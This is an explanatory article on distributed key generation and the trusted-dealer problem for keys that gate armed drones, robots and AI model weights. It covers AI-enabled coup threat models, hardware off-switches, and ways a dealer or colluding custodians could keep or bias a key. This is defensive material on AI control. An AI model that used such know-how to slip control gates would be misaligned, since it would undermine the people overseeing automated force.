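# The trusted dealer problem and distributed key generation for keys that gate automated force

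## What a force-gating key is and why its maker can keep a copy

A force-gating key is a secret number that someone must use before an automated system able to use force will start up or obey an order. The system may be an armed drone, a police robot or the AI model that runs either. One person with the key could command the machines alone, so some proposals would divide control of it among several custodians, who each hold a piece called a share. In a "k of n" split, there are n custodians, and any k of them, called a quorum, can use the key. Any k−1 of them learn nothing about it.

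Suppose a state splits the key to its armed drones among the defence ministry, the interior ministry, a parliamentary committee, the supreme court and the national audit office, so that commanding the drones is meant to require any three of the five shares. A technical office generated the key, computed the shares and delivered them, but it kept a copy of the key and can now command the drones alone. The five custodians can't detect the copy from their shares, which are genuine and work whenever three are combined. Cryptographers call a party in the office's position a trusted dealer. It generates a key and splits it, and everyone else trusts it to delete the original. The trusted dealer problem is that they have no way to check that it did.

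### Signing gates and decryption gates

Much of the technology here relies on key pairs. The private key is a very large random number that its owner keeps secret. The owner computes the public key from the private key and can give it to anyone. This computation is easy, but the pair is secure only if nobody can reverse it. To sign a message, the owner uses the private key to compute a short value that fits only that message, and anyone with the public key can check the fit. Anyone can also use the public key to encrypt a message, which can then be decrypted only with the private key.

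A signing gate makes a system obey only orders that carry a valid signature made with the force-gating key. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a research prototype for robots that take their plans from a language model. The operator signs a structured mission that names the robot, the actions, objects and places it covers, and a time limit. A separate program checks each action the model proposes against the signed mission and rejects any that fall outside it. Riskier actions need approval from more people. One operator can approve a trip down a public corridor, entering a restricted area requires an operator and a supervisor, and disabling a safety interlock can require t of n authorities. The paper's running example is a hospital delivery robot, but the same gate would work for an armed one.

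The cryptographic guarantee in such a design is only that someone without the signing key should be unable to produce a valid signature on a new mission, even after seeing signatures on many missions of their own choosing. It offers no protection against someone who has the key. Chepuri and Srivastava add that a signature shows only that a holder of the key approved the mission, not that the mission is safe or well written.

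In a decryption gate, the owner stores the system's model or software encrypted, so that nobody can run it without the key. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof of concept for language models. The software encrypts each of a model's weight matrices (the tables of numbers that make up the model) under its own random key, then encrypts all of those keys under one master key. The owner can post the resulting file in public because it is useless without the master key. The software is meant to protect commercial models, and guidance from the research institute RAND already lists encryption of this general kind among the security controls for model weights.

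Zhu and colleagues assume that a trustworthy service releases the master key to authorised users, and they leave protecting that service out of scope. In their procedure, the person packaging the model specifies the master key before encryption begins, so at least one party has the whole key from the start.

A group can share the power to decrypt as well as the power to sign. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes threshold public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message to a single public key and each custodian uses a share to produce a partial decryption that reveals nothing by itself. Combining enough partial decryptions recovers the message. A hidden copy is the whole key, or enough shares to rebuild it, held by someone outside the agreed procedure. A hidden copy of a signing key lets its holder give orders to machines that others own, while a hidden copy of a decryption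 key lets its holder run the model wherever there is a copy of the encrypted file.

### Who has proposed shared control, and why

The political argument comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Rulers today depend on soldiers to fight and officials to carry out instructions, and any of them can refuse. Robots that replace soldiers remove that check if they obey one person. A plotter would not need to control all the robots, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the remaining forces from intervening.

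Forethought suggests two ways to keep any one person from commanding too many autonomous weapons. Lower-ranking officers could each control a small group of machines, so a general would still have to work through human subordinates. Or a large group of machines could act together, but only on orders that several people had approved, with more approvals needed for larger changes of objective and possibly a court able to veto unlawful orders. The report also mentions requiring several parties' permission for access to AI models without guardrails, and says that security inside AI companies must hold against even the most senior insiders. It names no cryptographic mechanism for these measures. A signing gate with a split key is one way to require several approvals for an order, and a decryption gate with a split key is one way to guard the models.

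According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the US Senate's draft defence bill would essentially ban the use of AI to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". A split key is meant to restrain commanders who would break such a law as well as those who would obey it.

The most detailed plans for AI hardware are the reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces them. A flexHEG chip would carry an extra processor that checks how the owner uses the chip and enforces agreed rules, inside an enclosure that shows or resists tampering. The rules must be changeable, and whoever can change them has power over every chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne,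 2025) therefore proposes that the processor accept an update only if k of n parties have signed it, so that no single party could impose excessive restrictions. Its pseudocode skips signatures from unknown or repeated signers and accepts the update once it has counted k valid ones.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make major states the signers. In their basic version every state must sign, which gives each a veto and prevents any of them from using the rules for its own political ends. Their alternative requires only k of n votes. They say a state needs n−k votes to block a rule by itself, but the other states would then still have k votes, enough to pass it. The correct number is n−k+1. For the drone key, which is split 3 of 5, this means that three custodians must refuse before the other two are unable to use it.

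In these chips, each signer would have its own key pair instead of a share of a split key, and the assembler would set the signers' public keys in the chip. If each signer generates its own pair, nobody has to make a common key and there is no dealer to trust, although the signers must still trust whoever sets the list of public keys. This design is good where the machine can store several public keys and count signatures. A split key is for machines that check against a single public key and for encrypted files, which cannot count approvals and open for anyone who has the key.

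*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that puts thousands of small circuits in each AI chip, each of which blocks some necessary operation unless it has recently received a licence. The circuit sends out a fresh random number, an authority signs a licence for that number, and the circuit checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the silicon. Taking the chip apart would reveal no secret, but an attacker who obtained the private key could issue unlimited licences and bypass the switch completely. Petrie's remedies are a quorum of independent parties, storage in hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that generate and use keys), and separate keys for separate batches of chips.

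Petrie also considers what would happen if every copy of the key were lost. The chips would stop working permanently, so the paper recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places. Each backup is another copy of the key that someone has to make and look after. The public key is wired into the chip and can't be replaced once the chip is finished, so a person who copied the private key on the day it was created could go on using it for as long as those chips ran.

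None of this is in operational use. Forethought's report is a set of policy recommendations, and the off-switch exists only as a design on paper. The flexHEG reports end with a research plan, which Petrie and Aarne envision as a $10 million to $100 million effort. The robot gate and the encrypted model format exist as research software.

### Shamir's secret sharing

The usual way to split a key k of n is a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. The dealer hides the key as the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and gives each custodian one other point on the line.

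A small case shows all of it. Let the key be 6 and the split 2 of 3, and do all arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The dealer picks a random slope, here 7, and so has the line

f(z) = 6 + 7z (mod 11).

Each custodian receives the remainder when f(x) is divided by 11, where x is the custodian's number. Custodian 1 receives 2 because f(1) = 13, custodian 2 receives 9 because f(2) = 20, and custodian 3 receives 5 because f(3) = 27. The key is f(0), so no custodian may be numbered 0.

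Any two custodians can recover the key. If s is the key and a is the slope, the first share is s + a and the second is s + 2a, so twice the first minus the second is s. Custodians 1 and 2 hold 2 and 9, so they compute 2 × 2 − 9 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11. Custodians 2 and 3 first find the slope, 5 − 9 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. They then subtract twice the slope from 9 to get 9 − 14 = −5, which is again 6. The shares of custodians 1 and 3 differ by 3 over two steps, so twice the slope is 3 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 7, because 14 is 3 modulo 11, and the key is 2 − 7 = −5, or 6.

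One custodian alone gets nowhere. Custodian 1 knows that s + a = 2, and for every possible key there is exactly one slope that fits:

| Possible key | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope that gives share 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The dealer chose the slope at random from all eleven values, so the share is equally likely whatever the key is. Those values must include zero, because otherwise custodian 1 could rule out 2 as the key. The dealer must also use remainders. With ordinary whole numbers, custodian 2 would have received 20, which is the key plus twice the slope, and would know that the key was even.

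For a larger quorum of k out of n custodians, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree k−1 whose coefficients are random except for the key. Any k points determine the polynomial, but k−1 points leave every key possible. Real systems also use a much larger modulus than 11, commonly one of about 78 digits. This rules out lucky guesses and leaves too many candidates to try one by one. That matters because anyone can test a candidate signing key against the public key, so a lone custodian could quickly find the right one among eleven.

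### What the custodians have to take on trust

Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591), specify a widely cited method by which a quorum can sign without reassembling the key. RFC 9591 is an informational specification from the Crypto Forum Research Group, an internet research body. It leaves key generation out of scope, allowing the shares to come from either a trusted dealer or a protocol that the participants run together. Appendix C describes the dealer's version for reference, on the assumption that the dealer can be trusted to generate good randomness, delete the secret values after distributing the shares, and keep those values confidential.

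A custodian cannot check any of the three conditions from a share. If the dealer used a faulty random number generator, or picked 6 because an accomplice had asked for it, custodian 1 would still receive a 2 that looked like any other 2. The slope must be random too. If custodian 1 knew that this dealer's slope was always 7, subtracting 7 from the share would give −5, which is 6 modulo 11, and custodian 1 could recover alone a key that should have required two people. The dealing procedure in Appendix C's pseudocode also takes the secret key as an input and splits whatever number the dealer supplies. That number could be a year old and already known to others, who would still have it even if the dealer met the second condition by deleting every trace of it.

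Deletion is even harder to check, because the dealer sends the shares before it is supposed to delete the key. Custodian 1 already has the number 2, and nothing that happens later on the dealer's computer can change it. The custodians hold the same material whether or not the dealer deleted the key, so any test they run on it gives the same result in both cases, however much computing power they have. If they pooled all three shares, they would recover 6 and confirm that it was the key, but they would learn nothing about who else had it.

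The third condition, confidentiality, can also fail without anyone noticing. Malware on the dealer's computer, a memory dump or a colleague with a camera can capture the 6 while the dealer honestly believes that it has erased the only copy. A thief could also steal two of the shares the dealer computed, such as 2 and 9, and use them to recover the 6.

Appendix C requires the dealer to send each custodian a public commitment along with their share. The custodians must stop if their share does not match the commitment or if they have received different commitments. This check catches a dealer who hands out inconsistent shares. It does not stop or expose a dealer who keeps a copy of the key, because such a dealer wants to deliver correct shares so that the custodians have no reason to replace the key.

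The machine also cannot tell a signature made with the dealer's copy from one the custodians made together. In the type of signature that FROST produces, the signer picks a fresh random number r, derives a number c from the message and some public values, and computes r + c × key. Suppose r is 4 and c is 3. A dealer who kept the key, 6, computes 4 + 3 × 6 = 22, which is 0 modulo 11. Custodians 1 and 2 can reach the same value without rebuilding the key. (This example leaves out a step that FROST adds against forgery.) They contribute 1 and 3 to r, and multiply their shares, 2 and 9, by the weights 2 and −1 from the recovery formula. Custodian 1 computes 1 + 3 × 2 × 2 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. Custodian 2 computes 3 − 3 × 9 = −24, which is 9. The sum is 11, which is again 0.

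Connolly and colleagues intend this result. A FROST signature passes the same check as one from a single signer with the whole key, so existing equipment can verify it without modification. The drone in the opening example would therefore accept an order from the technical office as readily as one from three of the five custodians. If the drone keeps a reliable log, the custodians might later find an order that no quorum had signed, but only after the drone had carried it out. Misuse of a decryption key leaves even less evidence, since its holder can decrypt a copied file on a private computer.

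Whether custodians can rule out a hidden copy therefore depends on which of three ways the key was generated. A dealer can generate the key and split it into shares, but the custodians must then trust the dealer's claim that it kept no copy. A single device can generate the key at a key ceremony, a scripted and recorded event where several witnesses watch what the device and its operators do. Or the custodians can generate the key jointly through a distributed key generation (DKG) protocol, which gives each of them a share without anyone ever holding the whole key.

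## Choosing who generates the key

Somebody has to decide which body or bodies will generate the force-gating key before anyone picks a protocol or plans a ceremony. The United States chose a single body for its nuclear weapons, and the reasons this works there are the best argument for doing the same elsewhere.

### How the United States makes its nuclear codes

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, produces the nuclear codes. In NPR's *The revamped NSA museum opens with displays of former nuke secrets* (2022), Vince Houghton, director of the agency's museum in Maryland, described newly exhibited machines that had generated these codes from the 1980s until a couple of years earlier. Some of the codes show that a command really comes from the president, and others belong to particular weapons. Houghton said the agency needs supercomputers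 to help generate the codes, although the machine that prints them is fairly simple. Jeffrey Lewis, a professor at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, told NPR that the display shocked him because the government had always been so uncomfortable about sharing such things.

Official documents are vaguer. The Department of Defense's directive *National Security Agency/Central Security Service (NSA/CSS)* (2010) requires the agency to operate critical parts of the system that manages keys for secure equipment. An archived Department of Defense page lists the NSA, along with the defence and energy departments, among the bodies that maintain measures to control the use of nuclear weapons. Press reports are more specific. According to The Week's *Generating the nuclear codes and more*, the NSA generates and distributes every unlock and launch code through an automated process in a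 largely underground building near Finksberg, Maryland, and has a back-up site. Vice reports that the NSA prints a new code card for the president every day.

It is well established that the NSA makes the codes, because an NSA official has said so on the record, about machines that are on public display. The Finksberg details rest on press reports. Houghton did not tell NPR what the agency keeps after it prints a code, which is what matters most in judging whether a hidden copy could exist.

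### What a single generator does well

Having a single party generate the key is simple. One team runs one procedure on machines it knows, without having to pass messages between nine organisations that may run different software and distrust each other. Mistakes can occur in fewer places, and an inspector has one site to visit.

A single dealer can also vet its equipment and people more thoroughly than most groups could. The NSA reviews and approves the cryptographic equipment in US national security systems, and the 2010 directive classes every post in the agency as critical and sensitive. People who handle nuclear control material, such as sealed authenticators and coded switches (NIST glossary, *positive control material*), are also checked under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015). Officials investigate them before they start work and keep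 evaluating them afterwards. The programme includes drug tests, and officials can look at medical, police and credit records. A parliamentary committee that holds one share of a drone key is unlikely to put its members through similar checks.

The strongest argument for a single generator is probably recovery after a loss. If a fire destroys a set of codes or a thief takes one, the generator makes new ones and sends them out. Missile crews at one base replace their codes every year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes*, and a single launch site can take up to 20 hours. A group that generated its key jointly has nobody to ask for a replacement. If three of the five custodians of the drone key lose their shares and have no backups, the other two can't use the key and no one can restore it.

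Finally, a single generator leaves no doubt about who is responsible. If a copy of the key leaks, investigators know which director to question, whereas if nine members had generated it together, each could blame the others.

### When the generator answers to the person the key should restrain

These arguments work for nuclear codes because the codes are meant to let a missile crew tell the president from an impostor and to make a stolen weapon harder to use. The president is the codes' rightful user and doesn't need a hidden copy to give an order, so it does little harm that the agency making the codes answers to the president.

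Suppose an agency placed like the NSA generates a key meant to stop a leader from commanding drones alone. The Secretary of Defense has authority over the NSA and exercises it through an under secretary, and the president can assign the agency further duties. Three or four people therefore stand between the president and the machine that makes the key. Any of them could refuse an order to copy the key, but an order to keep an emergency backup, given years before anyone misused it, would look like a normal precaution.

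The safeguards around nuclear codes do little against this threat. Superiors vet their subordinates to guard against disloyalty, and in the reliability programme the commander alone is accountable for deciding who is fit for duty. The programme requires due process before anyone permanently loses a post, but a leader who picks the commanders still has a great deal of influence over who remains on duty. Replacing the codes every year makes a thief's old copy worthless but does not stop the generator, which also makes the next year's codes. A generator that can restore a lost key, an ability that counted in its favour, must have kept the key or something from which it can rebuild it.

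Forethought lists heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI. It warns that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, and it expects more from measures that no one can remove unilaterally. A central key generator inside the leader's chain of command does not meet that standard.

Moving key generation to another body only changes who has to be honest. If the supreme court's technical staff generated the drone key, the prime minister would have no easy way to get a copy, but the court's technicians would. Central generation is the better choice when a police chief may lawfully command a robot alone and the key only has to keep out thieves and hackers. When the key has to restrain the people in charge, several bodies should generate it together, and the choice of those bodies then matters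 more than the cryptography.

### What a group has to assume

Distributed key generation removes the dealer, but any k members still hold enough shares to rebuild the key. They could do so in private the next day and keep the key without the other members noticing. Joint generation is therefore secure only if no k members collude and no single party controls k of them.

In a 5 of 9 split, a party that controls three shares needs only two more, which it can get from any of the 15 possible pairs among the other six members. The key still formally requires five approvals, but for this party it works as a 2 of 6 key. The party can also block any order if two other members refuse, because only four shares would remain.

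The effect is larger than it looks. Suppose that each member outside the party's control would give in to a bribe or a threat with a probability of 10 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that enough of them give in is then:

| Shares the party already controls | Further shares it needs | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 0.09% |
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3 of 7 | 2.6% |
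| 3 | 2 of 6 | 11% |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 41% |
| 5 | none | certain |

Three captured shares raise the risk more than a hundredfold. The 10 per cent figure is invented, and assuming that members give in independently makes the group look safer than it is, because in a real coup the same soldiers may visit all nine offices on the same night.

### Testing whether members are independent

Nine members on a list may not be independent of one another. Four questions about each member help to check this: who appoints it and can dismiss it, whose law can compel it, who supplies its equipment, and who hosts its share. The aim is to find any party that appears in the answers for at least k members.

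Here is how two of the questions might come out for the five custodians of the drone key, in an imagined state with a prime minister:

| Custodian | Who appoints and can dismiss its head | Who runs the computer that stores its share |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | Prime minister | Defence ministry |
| Interior ministry | Prime minister | Interior ministry |
| Parliamentary committee | Parliament | Interior ministry |
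| Supreme court | Nobody can dismiss its judges | Supreme court |
| National audit office | Parliament | Interior ministry |

The prime minister controls two shares by appointment and needs one more. That is already poor for a 3 of 5 key, since any one of the three other bodies could complete the quorum. The hosting column is worse, because the interior ministry runs the government data centre where parliament and the audit office rent space, so its administrators may be able to reach a quorum of three shares. The prime minister can dismiss the interior minister, and so could reach those three shares as well as the defence ministry's, for a total of four. Neither column alone shows more than three shares within one party's reach, so whoever runs the test has to trace control across both columns.

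All five custodians are in one country and subject to its law, so an emergency decree or a new statute could order each of them to hand over its share. A foreign or international custodian would be beyond the reach of such an order, but few governments would accept giving it a say over their armed forces. A more modest protection for a domestic group is a law that bars any official from demanding a share, so that a leader who demanded one would at least have to break the law openly.

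Shared equipment can also link custodians, since a supplier that subverts its product may compromise everyone who bought it. In the United States, the approval process would add another link if a force-gating key counted as part of a national security system. The NSA, which is under the Secretary of Defense, would then approve the equipment for the key, even where the custodian was a court.

A group that passes all this can later fail as people leave and contracts change, so someone has to repeat the test at every change of custodian. A balanced group is also easier to agree on early. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have reason to support strong protections as long as nobody knows who might end up on the wrong side of a coup.

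### Multichain and Ronin

In two large cryptocurrency failures, the members of a group were less separate than they looked. Both involved a bridge, a service that locks a customer's assets on one network and issues equivalent tokens on another. Whoever controls a bridge's keys can take the deposits, so operators divide that control.

Multichain was a bridge that ran on a set of servers holding shares of its keys. The Fantom Foundation, a customer that sued Multichain, said its terms promised that these servers were "incapable of one-person control". The Singapore High Court's judgment in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024) records that someone moved more than US$127 million out of the bridge on 7 July 2023. Fantom told the court that Multichain's chief executive had had ultimate control of the assets all along. Multichain did not take part in the case. Fantom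 won by default, and the judge made no finding on that allegation.

However, Multichain gave much the same account in its own public statement. Blockworks' *Multichain* reports that the servers ran under the personal cloud account of the chief executive, known as Zhaojun. Chinese police had detained him on 21 May 2023 and confiscated his devices. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*, his sister gave the team access to his home computer, and they tried to keep the service going with credentials stored there. In that account, the team blamed an unknown party for the first transfer, which it put at $130 million, and said the sister had moved about $107 million more on 9 and 10 July to protect it. Blockworks instead reports that the team held Zhaojun and his sister responsible for the first transfer. The analysis firm Chainalysis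 thought an inside job was possible, according to Blockworks' *Multichain’s $130M exploit potentially an inside job*.

Whoever took the money, splitting the key was pointless once every share sat behind one login. Asking who hosted each share would have exposed this quickly. The arrangement also meant that one arrest cut the team off from all of its servers at once. A state that keeps five custodians' shares in one data centre risks both theft of the key and loss of access to it.

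Ronin, the bridge for the online game Axie Infinity, had a better-designed group of signers but lost more. It had nine validators, each with its own signing key, and a withdrawal needed five signatures. These were separate keys rather than shares of one key, but in both cases control depends on how many a party holds. Sky Mavis, the company behind the bridge, ran four of the nine validators. On 23 March 2022 an attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million of the dollar-linked coin USDC, worth around $622 million according to Fortune (2022). The FBI later attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers based in North Korea.

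Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) explains how the attacker got from four signatures to five. A phishing attack on an employee gave the attacker access to Sky Mavis's systems and its four validators. A fifth validator belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate organisation. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, the Axie DAO had allowed it to sign transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Three months later the attacker used it from inside Sky Mavis's systems to obtain the fifth signature. No one noticed the theft for six days, until a user complained about being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether.

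Sky Mavis had four of the nine validators, one signature short of a quorum, and an old permission to sign for the Axie DAO supplied the fifth. A reviewer asking the four questions might have missed this, because the Axie DAO really was a separate organisation. The reviewer also has to ask who can get a member to sign, or can sign in its name, even without holding its key. If the custodian of a force-gating key lets the defence ministry's computer approve routine orders on its behalf during a busy month, the ministry has a second share for that month.

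Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) names the small number of validators as the root cause, and the company planned to expand to 21 and eventually to more than 100. That diagnosis seems incomplete, because 21 validators under majority rule would be no safer if one intrusion could reach eleven of them. The immediate remedy was to raise the threshold from five of nine validators to eight. An attacker with Sky Mavis's four validators would then need four of the other five, but all withdrawals would stop if any two validators were offline. Ronin had originally chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the network. A high threshold is practical only if the members are reliable, and a military that needs its drones in an emergency will also be tempted to set a low one.

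### Requiring consent from every branch of government

In an ordinary k of n split, any k shares can use the key, no matter who holds them. Suppose three ministers, three legislators and three judges each hold one share of a 6 of 9 key. The ministers and legislators can use it without any judge. Of the 84 possible groups of six, only 27 contain two people from each branch. Raising the threshold to seven would require at least one judge, since the other two branches hold only six shares, but those six people would need only one compliant judge to join them.

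Splitting the key in two layers fixes this. In the first layer each branch gets a number, and the key is the sum of all three. With the small key from the earlier example, 6, and remainders after division by 11, the executive might get 9, the legislature 3 and the judiciary 5. The sum is 17, which is 6 modulo 11. In the second layer each branch splits its own number 2 of 3 among its officials by Shamir's method:

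| Branch | Its number | Random slope | First official | Second official | Third official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | 9 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Legislature | 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Judiciary | 5 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 6 |

To use the key, two officials from each branch recover their branch's number. The first two judges, for instance, double 9 and subtract 2 to get 16, which is 5 modulo 11. The three branches then add their results. In practice, the officials don't need to assemble the key. Every step involves only addition or multiplication by a known number, so they can sign with their separate shares, much as custodians 1 and 2 did earlier.

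Suppose that all three ministers and all three legislators conspire. They know 9 and 3, which add up to 12, or 1 modulo 11, so the key is 1 plus the judiciary's number, modulo 11. That number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and so is the key. If one judge joins them, seven of the nine officials are working together, but they still cannot use the key, because a single share of a 2 of 3 split reveals nothing about the judiciary's number.

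The drawback is that any two judges, any two ministers or any two legislators can stop every order, whereas in the 6 of 9 split it takes four people to do that. The scheme also guarantees only that each branch takes part, not that the branches are independent. If the president has appointed all three judges and leads the party that controls the legislature, one person may in effect control all three numbers. The tests of independence therefore apply to each branch as they do to any other member.

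Someone also has to choose the numbers in the first layer. If one office picks 9, 3 and 5, it is a trusted dealer again and can keep the key, 6. If each branch picks its own number at random and keeps it secret, the key is whatever the three add up to, and nobody has to know the total. But a clerk in each branch still picks the number and splits it among the officials. The clerk could keep a copy and give that branch's consent alone, unless the officials also generate their number jointly.

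## Generating a key jointly, step by step

In distributed key generation, every custodian picks a secret random number and splits it among the whole group. The key is the sum of those numbers, but nobody computes it. Each custodian adds the pieces it has received, and that total is its share of the key. The arithmetic is barely harder than Shamir's, but some custodians may cheat, so the others need a way to check numbers they can't see.

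### Feldman's check on shares

Most protocols use a check from Feldman's *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (1987). It relies on a calculation that is easy in one direction and very hard in the other. Take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after division by 23:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
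| Power of 2, modulo 23 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The eleventh power is 1 again and the list repeats, so the exponents follow the same arithmetic modulo 11 as the keys and shares in the earlier example. Multiplying two entries adds their exponents. For instance, 8 and 9 have exponents 3 and 5, and their product is 72, or 3 modulo 23, which has exponent 3 + 5 = 8.

Anyone can look up an exponent in a table of eleven entries, but nobody knows how to find one with an ordinary computer when there are as many entries as a real system uses. This is the discrete logarithm problem. It allows the exponent to serve as a private key and the power as the public key, so the private key 6 from the earlier example has the public key 18.

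Feldman's dealer splits the key as Shamir's does, but also publishes a commitment to each number in the formula. For the line 6 + 7z, the commitments are 2⁶ = 18 and 2⁷ = 13, modulo 23. Custodian 2, whose share is 9, computes 2⁹ = 6 and checks that it equals 18 × 13², which is also 6. That product is 2 raised to the power 6 + 7 × 2, but the custodian can calculate it without using the 6 or the 7. A wrong share, such as 8, would give 2⁸ = 3 and fail. Since the two commitments belong to only one line, all shares that pass the check lie on that line, and any two custodians holding such shares will recover the same key. A scheme in which recipients can check their shares against a public commitment is called verifiable secret sharing (VSS).

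The check weakens the key's secrecy somewhat. Shamir's shares alone hide the key from any amount of computing power, but once the 18 is public, only the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem protects the 6. A signing key is no less secure as a result, because its public key has to be published anyway. Even with the check, the dealer still knows the 6.

### Pedersen's protocol with three custodians

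Pedersen (1991), in *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party*, removed the dealer by having every custodian deal part of the key. Suppose three custodians want a 2-of-3 key. Each picks a random line whose height at zero is that custodian's contribution to the key, and broadcasts commitments to the line's slope and its height at zero. Each then privately sends the other two custodians one point each on the line and keeps a third point.

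| | Secret line | Public commitments | Piece for custodian 1 | Piece for custodian 2 | Piece for custodian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian 1 | 3 + 2z | 8 and 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Custodian 2 | 5 + 4z | 9 and 16 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Custodian 3 | 9 + z | 6 and 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Combined | nobody computes it | 18 and 13 | 2 | 9 | 5 |

Every custodian checks each piece by Feldman's method. Custodian 2 has received 7 from custodian 1, so it computes 2⁷ and 8 × 4² modulo 23 and confirms that both are 13. It then adds 7, 2 and 0 to get its share, 9. Anyone can multiply the public contributions, 8 × 9 × 6, modulo 23 to get the joint public key, 18.

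The shares are 2, 9 and 5. The three lines add up to 17 + 7z, which is 6 + 7z modulo 11, so these are the same shares that the dealer gave out in the earlier example with the key 6 and the slope 7. The custodians can use them in the same way, and a drone still checks signatures against 18. But here nobody computed the key 6. Custodian 1 knew only its own 3 and a single point on each of the other lines.

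The custodians should still delete their lines afterwards, but this matters much less than a dealer's deletion does. A thief trying to add up leftover contributions would need all three, so the attempt would fail if even one custodian had really deleted its line. The group also depends less on any single random number generator. If custodian 1's machine had always produced a 3, the sum would still be unpredictable as long as some honest custodian's contribution was random.

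Pedersen proved that the published commitments are of no use to a group of fewer than k custodians, because the group could have made up numbers that looked the same from only the public contributions and its own pieces.

In the 1991 version, custodians sign the pieces they send. A custodian who receives a bad piece publishes it with the sender's signature, so the sender can't deny having sent it, and then stops. In a later version, called Joint-Feldman, the group can continue without a custodian who cheats. If custodian 2 complains about custodian 1, custodian 1 must publish the disputed piece. If that piece fits the commitments, custodian 2 uses it and the group continues. A false complaint does little harm, since it reveals only a number that the complainer already had. The group excludes a custodian who publishes a piece that doesn't fit or who receives at least k complaints. At most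 k−1 custodians are assumed to be dishonest, so at least one of k complaints must come from an honest custodian.

After a custodian is excluded, the others leave out everything that came from that custodian. Without custodian 1, the key in the example would be 5 + 9 = 14, or 3 modulo 11, and the public key would be 9 × 6 = 54, or 8 modulo 23.

Pedersen's protocol is in use today. Fedimint makes software for groups that jointly look after bitcoin, and its *Distributed Key Generation* describes how the project runs the protocol once, when a group is founded.

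### How two custodians can bias the key

The standard definition of security comes from Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007), in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, a paper they wrote with Tal Rabin and first presented in 1999. It has four conditions, which must hold even if attackers control up to k−1 custodians:

- Any k shares from honest custodians give the same key.
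- All honest custodians end up with the public key that matches it.
- The key is equally likely to be any of the possible numbers.
- The attackers learn nothing about the key beyond what the public key already reveals. More exactly, someone who knew only the public key could have made up everything the attackers saw.

Joint-Feldman fails the condition that all keys be equally likely, because excluding a participant changes the key, and attackers can see how it would change before deciding whether to cause the exclusion. Suppose the prime minister controls the defence and interior ministries, two of the participants in the 3 of 5 drone key, and wants the public key to end in a binary 0. The defence ministry sends bad pieces to the supreme court and the audit office, and both complain, which leaves it one complaint short of the three that would exclude it. The two ministries then work out the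 public key with and without the defence ministry's contribution.

If the public key with the defence ministry's contribution ends in 0, the defence ministry publishes correct pieces and stays in. If it ends in 1, the interior ministry makes the third complaint. The group then excludes the defence ministry, and the resulting public key ends in 0 half of the time. This raises the chance of a 0 from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

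Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Rabin repaired the protocol by making the custodians settle who is in the group before anyone can work out the public key. Their version uses another of Pedersen's verifiable schemes, which masks the first random line with a second. Let the second base be 3, and let custodian 1 mask 3 + 2z with 4 + 6z. Its commitments are 2³ × 3⁴ = 4 and 2² × 3⁶ = 18, modulo 23. No one can learn anything about the contribution, 3, from the 4, because every contribution from 0 to 10 has a mask that gives 4. For example, a contribution of 0 with a mask of 3 gives 2⁰ × 3³ = 4.

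Custodian 1 sends custodian 2 the values of its two lines at 2, which are 7 and 5. Custodian 2 computes 2⁷ × 3⁵ = 8 and compares it with 4 × 18², which is also 8. All complaints and exclusions happen at this stage. Afterwards the remaining custodians publish the ordinary Feldman commitments, and the public key becomes visible only then. If one of them refuses to publish, the others pool their pieces of its line, recover its contribution and count it anyway, so a custodian who dislikes the key can't change it by leaving.

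The mask works only if nobody knows which power of 2 the second base is. In this example the second base, 3, is 2⁸, and a custodian who knew the exponent 8 could later claim that the commitment 4 was to a contribution of either 3 or 0. The group should therefore derive the second base from a public phrase by a fixed calculation, rather than accept one that a member proposes.

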